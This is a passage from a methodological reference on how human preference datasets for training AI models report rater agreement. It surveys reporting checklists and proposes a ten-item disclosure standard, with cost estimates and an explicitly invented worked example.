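| Instrument | Overlap sample | Named coefficient | Agreement before filtering | Rater composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for Datasets | No | No | No, but asks about raw data | Type of worker and pay |
| Data statements (2018 version) | No | No | No | Demographics and training |
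| CrowdWorkSheets | No | No, but asks about disagreement | No, but asks how answers became labels | Selection and demographics |
| Croissant's responsible-AI vocabulary | Labels per item | No separate field | No | Platform and demographics |
| HEDS 3.0 | Implied by the agreement question | Yes | No | Number, type, recruitment and training |
| ACL checklist | No | No | No | Recruitment, pay and demographics |
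| NeurIPS checklist | No | No | No | Pay only |
| GRRAS | Yes | Yes, with its uncertainty | No, but asks whether ratings were independent | Rater population, training and experience |
| AAPOR's disclosure rules | No | No | No, but asks about exclusions | Recruitment and sample size |
| EU documentation duties | No | No | No, but ask about filtering | No |

Most of the instruments ask who the raters were, but only HEDS and GRRAS ask for an agreement coefficient. None explicitly asks for agreement before filtering, so NVIDIA could answer the HEDS question for HelpSteer3-Preference by reporting only the kappa after filtering.

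GRRAS would need the least adaptation for preference data. Researchers who follow it report how they chose the items and raters, how many of each they used, and whether the raters judged independently. But it is meant for studies whose purpose is to measure reliability. A developer who wants training data has less reason to pay for second labels, and most templates written for datasets do not provide such a reason.

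### Why checklists have changed little

The ACL checklist is the best test so far of whether reporting checklists work, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues have data from four years on either side of its introduction. They scored each task by the share of applicable details its paper reported. The average score rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, increased slightly in 2022 when the checklist took effect, and then grew more slowly than before. They found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

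The checklist may have worked despite the slowdown. It may have formalized habits that were already spreading, and the NeurIPS checklist had raised awareness a year earlier. Scores at three large conferences also became more similar after 2022, possibly because the checklist helped the lower-scoring ones catch up. The audit cannot separate these explanations because it had no comparable group of conferences without a checklist.

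An overall score also mixes details the checklist requests with details it leaves out. The appendix lets readers look at them separately.

| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | In the ACL checklist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 37% | 63% | Yes |
| Guidelines | 20% | 40% | Yes |
| Recruitment | 87% | 92% | Yes |
| Annotators' gender | 1% | 8% | Yes, as part of demographics |
| Number of annotators | 49% | 68% | No |
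| Training | 13% | 21% | No |
| Agreement metric | 34% | 42% | No |
| Annotators per item | 69% | 63% | No |
| Filtering | 28% | 24% | No |

Reporting of payment and guidelines, both on the checklist, improved most, while authors became less likely to report the number of annotators per item, which is not on it. This fits the idea that authors report what is on the checklist. But reporting of the total number of annotators, which is not on the checklist either, rose by 19 points, and some of the gains began before 2022. Comparing yearly trends for listed and unlisted details would test the checklist's effect better than the overall score does.

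Even for the details on the list, authors have faced little penalty for a poor answer. ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021) introduced the checklist as a way to "inform and educate". *Responsible NLP Research Checklist* (2024), a copy of the form from a later paper, states that failing to answer positively is "not grounds for rejection". Authors can answer "no" if they justify it. That flexibility is reasonable, since a question may not suit every study, but a completed checklist therefore does not guarantee a well-documented dataset.

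Mei and colleagues also note that authors complete checklists without outside validation and that reviewers rarely audit them. A reviewer can confirm in a few seconds that a paper mentions payment, but checking an agreement figure requires the individual labels, which authors seldom have to submit. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* state that reviewers wrongly send many papers to ethics review because of missing sections or badly completed checklists, and suggest that some of these problems should go to the editor instead.

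Enforcement has become somewhat stricter. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), a misleading checklist can lead to rejection without review, and accepted papers now appear with their completed checklists attached, so any reader can compare the answers with the paper. The change came too late to affect the papers that Mei and colleagues coded by hand, and it could have affected at most the final months of the larger audit, so its effect is still unknown.

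Longer forms can take substantial effort to complete, as Shimorina and Belz (2022) acknowledged about their Human Evaluation Datasheet. Belz and Thomson reply that the effort falls with practice and is worth it. They also recommend completing the form before the experiment begins, as a public plan. However, the online form does not send answers to a server, so researchers download their answers and decide for themselves whether to publish them.

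Their advice on timing matters especially for agreement. An author who reaches a conference checklist after collecting the data can still add the payment rate or attach the instructions, but cannot report agreement if no two raters judged the same item. Collecting second labels then means finding the raters again and paying them, usually close to a deadline. The form asks for a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample the study needs and also has to be done in advance. Mei and colleagues found no power analyses in 284 papers.

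The published ACL checklists make it easy to measure how accurately authors answer them. Researchers could draw a few hundred checklists at random, have two people independently check each "yes" against the paper, and report how often the paper contained the promised information.

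## A minimum reporting standard for preference data

Developers can report agreement only if they planned for it, so a standard for preference data has to cover how they collect labels as well as what they publish. The table compares ten of the datasets discussed so far.

| Dataset | Labels per item | Who overlapped | Agreement reported | Filtering before that figure | All labels public, with rater codes | What is known about raters |
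|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries | 1 for most | Raters, on a shared pool | 72% | Indifferent cases left out | Yes, for released comparisons | Anonymous survey |
| InstructGPT | 1 for most | Training raters | 72.6% | Raters screened for agreement | No | Screening test, anonymous survey |
| Helpful and Harmless | 1 | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% | Near-ties left out | No | Recruitment, survey |
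| Safe RLHF | Unclear | Unclear | 62–69% | Unclear | No | Number, screening test |
| HelpSteer2 | 3–5 | Vendor's raters | Weighted kappa 0.465, then 0.791 | One early figure, one after filtering | Labels, in a later release | Number, country |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3–5 | Vendors' raters, some of them specialists | Weighted kappa 0.890 | Outlying labels and comparisons removed | No | Number, countries, expertise |
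| MultiPref | 4 | Two crowdworkers, two experts | Weighted kappa 0.268 | None after release | Yes | Recruitment, education |
| PRISM | 1 | Nobody | None possible | – | Yes | Detailed profiles |
| PrivacyAlign | 2–6 | Crowdworkers | Kappa 0.606 | Low-quality raters removed | Retained labels | Recruitment, pay, number |
| Search-result grades | 3 or more | Contractors with degrees | Alpha 0.571 | One rater removed | Retained labels | Number, expertise, pay |

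All ten datasets come with at least a brief description of the raters, and all but PRISM have some agreement figure. Readers cannot rank these figures because some are percentages and others use one of three coefficients, and they compare different kinds of people after different removals. The datasets differ most in what outsiders can recalculate. Outsiders can calculate alpha for MultiPref but not for InstructGPT or the Helpful and Harmless data. None of the ten provides an alpha from before any removals together with a confidence interval and the labels used to calculate it.

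### The proposed standard

The ten items below are this reference's proposal, and no conference, company or regulator has adopted them. Existing reporting guidelines cover parts of the list. The closest recent ones come from Kunilovskaya and colleagues, who recommend that every paper report ten details, from recruitment to annotation instructions. Agreement is not one of their ten because it can't be measured when a task has only one annotator. It falls under a general request for other relevant details, so a developer who buys one label per comparison could follow their recommendations without measuring agreement.

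Eight items are required:

1. Draw a random overlap sample. At least two raters independently judge comparisons drawn from the whole dataset, without knowing which ones are shared. Anthropic suspected that the sample in its agreement check was unrepresentative, so nobody knows how far its 63% applies to the rest of the data.
2. Publish the full table of paired labels, showing how often each combination occurred. Readers can then calculate any coefficient. The yes-or-no answers about search results had a kappa of 0.41 and an AC1 of 0.85, and a developer could have published only the higher one.
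3. Give alpha with its confidence interval and scale type, beside percent agreement. The scale type matters whenever raters can call a tie. In *ResponseRank*'s length-filtered copy of MultiPref, *ResponseRank* counted 26% of the labels as ties, so dropping them could change alpha considerably. Schmidt and colleagues report an alpha of 0.571 with an interval of 0.535 to 0.604, and name the squared distance they used.
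4. Report agreement before filtering, and every removal rule with counts, including the vendor's removals. NVIDIA and its vendor excluded about half of HelpSteer2's annotations, but the rules with published numbers explain less than half of that.
5. State how many raters stand behind each released label, and how reliable the combined label is. A reader who saw only the 0.802 for averaged search grades would overestimate the individual raters. For majority votes, which have no simple formula, a second panel can judge a small sample again.
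6. Publish the codebook and its versions, and mark each label with the version in force. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF give opposite instructions on whether a helpful answer must be correct.
7. Describe recruitment, training, pay and composition. A narrower pool of raters can raise alpha without anyone judging more carefully. Country and language belong in every report. Age, gender or politics matter more when the questions touch on values, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against collecting sensitive details without a good reason.
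8. Show how concentrated the labels are, with the number of raters, the effective number and the largest share. At one stage about 20 people had supplied 80% of Anthropic's data. Tamber and colleagues let each PrivacyAlign rater judge only six items, which puts the effective number at 586 or more out of 599.

Two further items are recommended, because they do not suit every project:

9. Repeat some items with the same raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that the most widely used preference datasets lack such repeats. Without them, nobody can separate changeable answers from stable differences between people. Repeats work poorly when each person judges only six items.
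10. Release individual labels under pseudonyms where raters have consented. *RE-PO* and Zhang and colleagues differ on how many raters MultiPref had, and the rater codes let anyone check. Schmidt and colleagues replaced names and email addresses with one-way hashes and withheld raters' comments, which they had not fully screened for personal information. Random codes are safer than plain hashes, because someone who guesses an email address can hash it and look for a match.

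If developers buy extra labels when raters disagree, they should calculate agreement in the overlap sample only from the labels collected before that decision. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of comparisons, a third judges the other 30%, and nobody calls a tie. On each contested comparison, one of the three pairs of raters now agrees. Average agreement rises to 80% if every comparison counts equally, but falls to 62.5% if every pair of raters counts equally. PrivacyAlign sought more labels when there was no clear majority and gave items equal weight, so its 78.1% agreement on preferences may be somewhat too high.

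A company that keeps its data private could use a reduced form:

| Publish in full | Publish in summary | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the overlap sample and how the company drew it | Main criteria in the codebook, their order of priority, and dates of changes | Prompts and responses |
| Paired-label counts, percent agreement, and alpha with its interval | Reasons for removals, with the number of raters and labels removed for each | Individual labels |
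| Agreement before and after filtering | Recruitment channels, training, pay range and countries | Names of vendors |
| Panel size and reliability, number of raters, and effective number | Self-agreement, if measured | Rater profiles |

### What the overlap sample costs

Suppose two raters agree on about 70% of comparisons and choose left and right equally often. Alpha is then about 2a − 1, so its margin of error is twice that of the percentage:

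margin = 2 × 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

A margin of 0.05 requires 1,291 doubly labeled comparisons. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons with one label each, that means 1.3% more labels.

| Margin on alpha | Comparisons with a second label | Extra labels in a set of 100,000 | Extra labels in a set of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 0.10 | 323 | 0.3% | 3% |
| ± 0.05 | 1,291 | 1.3% | 13% |
| ± 0.03 | 3,586 | 3.6% | 36% |

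The number of second labels needed does not depend on dataset size, so collecting them adds proportionally more work to small projects. A developer with 10,000 comparisons might reasonably accept a margin of 0.10.

The calculation assumes independent comparisons. If the sample includes four comparisons from each conversation, and agreement on them has a correlation of 0.3, the same precision requires about 2,450 comparisons. Drawing one comparison per conversation avoids most of this increase. Separate estimates for subgroups also require more labels. Estimating alpha for each of five languages, each with a margin of 0.05, would take about 6,500 second labels in total.

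Adding a third label to a comparison is nearly as efficient as adding a second. With three raters per comparison, a margin of 0.05 takes about 676 comparisons and 1,352 extra labels. The developer can therefore choose the number of raters based on what else it wants to learn, using more comparisons to cover more topics or more raters per comparison to make panels easier to study.

The cost of labels depends mostly on who the raters are. PreferRead paid crowdworkers $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, so 1,300 labels would cost about $390 before fees. Schmidt and colleagues paid their contractors $35 an hour, so 1,300 labels would cost about $3,800 at five minutes per comparison. Difficult expert work can cost far more. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that coding and adjudicating 72 annotation tasks took about €6,300 of staff time, or €88 per task. At that rate, 1,300 tasks would cost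 about €114,000, and it would be sensible to label fewer tasks and accept a wider interval.

### A completed form

The dataset in this example, InventedPrefs, is invented, and so are all its figures.

| Item | Entry for InventedPrefs (invented) |
|---|---|
| Task | 100,000 comparisons; raters choose left or right, with no ties; random placement of responses |
| Overlap sample | 1,300 random comparisons, one per conversation, with two raters each |
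| Paired labels | Both left: 452. One left, one right: 390. Both right: 458 |
| Agreement before filtering | 70.0%; nominal alpha 0.40 (95% interval 0.35–0.45), coded by side |
| Removals | 5 raters who failed questions with known answers (1,300 labels); 9 raters with a median time under ten seconds (2,300 labels); none for disagreement; 96,500 comparisons left |
| Agreement after filtering | 71.5%; alpha 0.43 (0.38–0.48), on 1,210 comparisons |
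| Panel | None; each released label is one rater's choice |
| Codebook | Version 1: alpha 0.37 on 520 comparisons. Version 2, which puts accuracy before detail: alpha 0.42 on 780. Both public |
| Recruitment, training and pay | Data vendor; two-hour tutorial; $18 an hour |
| Composition | United States: 60% of raters, 45% of labels. Philippines: 40% of raters, 55% of labels. Women: 52% of raters, 41% of labels |
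| Concentration | 250 raters; effective number 118; largest share 3% |
| Repeated items | 500, two per rater, at least a week apart with sides swapped; same response chosen in 78% |
| Individual labels | Public, with random rater codes; demographics as totals only |

A reader can tell from this form that inattentive raters were not the main source of disagreement, because removing them raised alpha by only 0.03. Alpha was 0.05 higher under the second codebook, but a gap of up to 0.10 could easily be chance with samples of this size, so the developer should not advertise the revision as an improvement.

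The repeats are more informative. Raters agreed with themselves 78% of the time, which corresponds to an alpha of about 0.56, compared with 0.40 between raters. The alpha between raters is 0.60 short of perfect agreement. About 0.44 of that shortfall therefore comes from people changing their own answers, and about 0.16 from stable differences between people. Clearer questions or more distinct responses would probably help this developer more than a separate model for each type of user.

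The form also gives a target for the reward model's accuracy. If raters are interchangeable, the best possible accuracy on a new rater's labels is between 70% and 82%, depending on how the disagreement is spread. A developer who reports 90% should check for a leak between the training and test data.

### Whether to set a pass mark

With an alpha of 0.40, InventedPrefs would fail both of the customary thresholds from content analysis. But a fixed threshold would reward the wrong things in this field, even though it is easy to enforce and hard to dispute. The developer could raise alpha to about 0.67 by averaging three raters per comparison, or to 0.80 by averaging six, without improving the instructions. Deleting contested comparisons would also raise alpha and would cost even less. Applying the threshold to unfiltered labels from single raters would prevent both, but it would also penalize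 developers who ask about matters of taste.

Disclosure alone avoids these problems, but a reader may not know whether an agreement figure of 0.40 is good enough, and a developer can publish a very low figure and then use the data for anything. The field of content analysis also relied largely on advice and disclosure, and its reporting improved slowly.

A threshold that depends on use is the best of the three options. The developer would name the intended use before collecting data, state the lowest acceptable reliability and the reason for it, and later compare that level with the lower end of the confidence interval. This follows the argument of Hayes and Krippendorff that a minimum should reflect the planned analysis. Different uses lead to quite different minimums:

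- For training a reward model, more labels can often make up for random disagreement. If all comparisons are equally contested, the number of labels needed to identify the majority's choice grows roughly with (1 − alpha)/alpha. An alpha of 0.26 then requires nearly twice as many labels as 0.40. More labels do not correct a habit that raters share.
- For a test set, errors in the labels directly affect the score. With 70% agreement and equally contested comparisons, 18% of single labels contradict the majority's choice. The majority vote of five raters reduces this to about 5%. If the disagreement instead comes from coin-flip comparisons, the developer should mark those as ties, because more raters will not produce a meaningful winner.
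- For rare safety problems, the main question is whether a second rater repeats the first one's warnings. In PrivacyAlign this happened for only 27% of omission labels. A developer could set the minimum on this rate instead of on alpha.

Developers could still choose a minimum level of agreement that suits them, but publishing it in advance makes this harder. The organizers of a benchmark or safety test can also set their own minimum. Datasets in general should pass or fail only on whether they include a random overlap sample and whether agreement was measured before filtering. A dataset with an alpha of 0.25 can therefore pass.

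### Cost, gaming and secrecy

For a large dataset, second labels are worth funding, even though some developers will object that they take money away from new comparisons. An extra 1.3% of training data would hardly change a reward model, while the same number of second labels would show how reproducible the other 98.7% are. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly argue that small subsets of repeated items can be useful, even though full checks are expensive. They acknowledge that how much checking is enough to improve the data remains an open question.

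Writing the report also takes time. Mei and colleagues accept that a team releasing models quickly may put speed first, but ask it to state the trade-off. Their sample paragraph covers the coders, training, agreement and guidelines of their own study in under 200 words. The form for preference data is longer, but labeling software can count the paired labels, removals and labels per rater.

Gaming is a more serious problem, because buyers will compare alphas even without a pass mark. Most of the obvious tricks would leave traces in a complete form:

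| Way to raise alpha | Where a reader could notice it |
|---|---|
| Choose easy comparisons for the overlap sample | A reward model is more accurate on the sample than on the rest |
| Delete dissenting labels | Agreement before filtering, and counts of removals |
| Pick a flattering coefficient | The paired-label table |
| Tell unsure raters to choose the shorter answer | The codebook |
| Recruit people with similar tastes | Recruitment and composition |
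| Average more raters | Panel size, beside single-rater alpha |

Two ways of inflating agreement would be harder to detect. A vendor could remove disagreements before delivering the labels, and the developer would then unknowingly report a figure that is too high. Contracts should require vendors to deliver every label, or at least a count of those they removed. Raters could also confer, which would raise agreement without showing in the table. Not telling raters which comparisons are shared gives them less opportunity to confer, but a group could still settle on common habits.

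Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some material private, since prompts may contain users' private information and detailed instructions can reveal product plans. These reasons do not apply to a table of agreement counts. OpenAI published InstructGPT's agreement rates and described how it screened raters while keeping the comparisons private. Wang and colleagues note that Meta disclosed little more about Llama 2's preference data than its size, over a million comparisons. For Llama 3, Meta gave a single total of 10 million samples covering both preference data and example responses. Llama 2's paper did report agreement, so Meta evidently did not consider such a figure too sensitive to publish.

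A reader still has to trust a company that releases only totals. An auditor who signed a confidentiality agreement could recalculate alpha from the individual labels and check the removals against the vendor's records. This would reveal no more to competitors than the reduced form does.

### When language models label alongside people

Many developers now mix labels from people and language models. The form should identify the source of each label and keep human–human, human–model and model–model agreement separate. Repeated runs of one model should be reported with the repeated items, because they measure that model's consistency. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting each model's exact version, prompts, decision rules, context handling and sampling settings, and how the researchers validated its labels.

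Their own audit shows why the comparison group matters. Gemini matched the final human labels 79.9% of the time, slightly more often than two people matched each other (79.2%). This is not evidence that Gemini is better, because the final labels came from discussion, which removes many individual errors. Gemini agreed with the labels people gave before discussion 74.8% of the time. Its alpha was 0.602, still close to the 0.585 between people, so the model may be about as reliable as a human coder.

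He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, proposed replacing one person at a time with a model and checking whether the group's alpha changes. They tested GPT-4o mini on film ratings and on judgments of whether political statements were true. The model passed if the change was reliably smaller than a margin based on the difference between two groups of people.

| Task | Human raters | Alpha, people only | One person replaced by the model | One person replaced by random labels |
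|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings | 19 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 |
| Truth of statements | 43 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 |

GPT-4o mini passed the test on films and failed it on statements, although alpha barely changed in either case. In the second row, even random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008 in a group of 43, so a stable alpha is poor evidence that a model judges as people do. The p-values for films also tended to fall as the researchers drew more bootstrap samples, even though extra samples add no new evidence. A more direct test would compare the model's average agreement with each person to the average agreement between two people on the same items.

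Models can also influence human labels even when they don't supply labels themselves. In PrivacyAlign, raters gave their own answers, then saw an AI-generated comparison of the two messages and could revise. This is better than showing the analysis first, as PKU-SafeRLHF did, because it preserves an independent judgment. A developer who uses this design should keep both the original and revised answers and calculate alpha from the originals.
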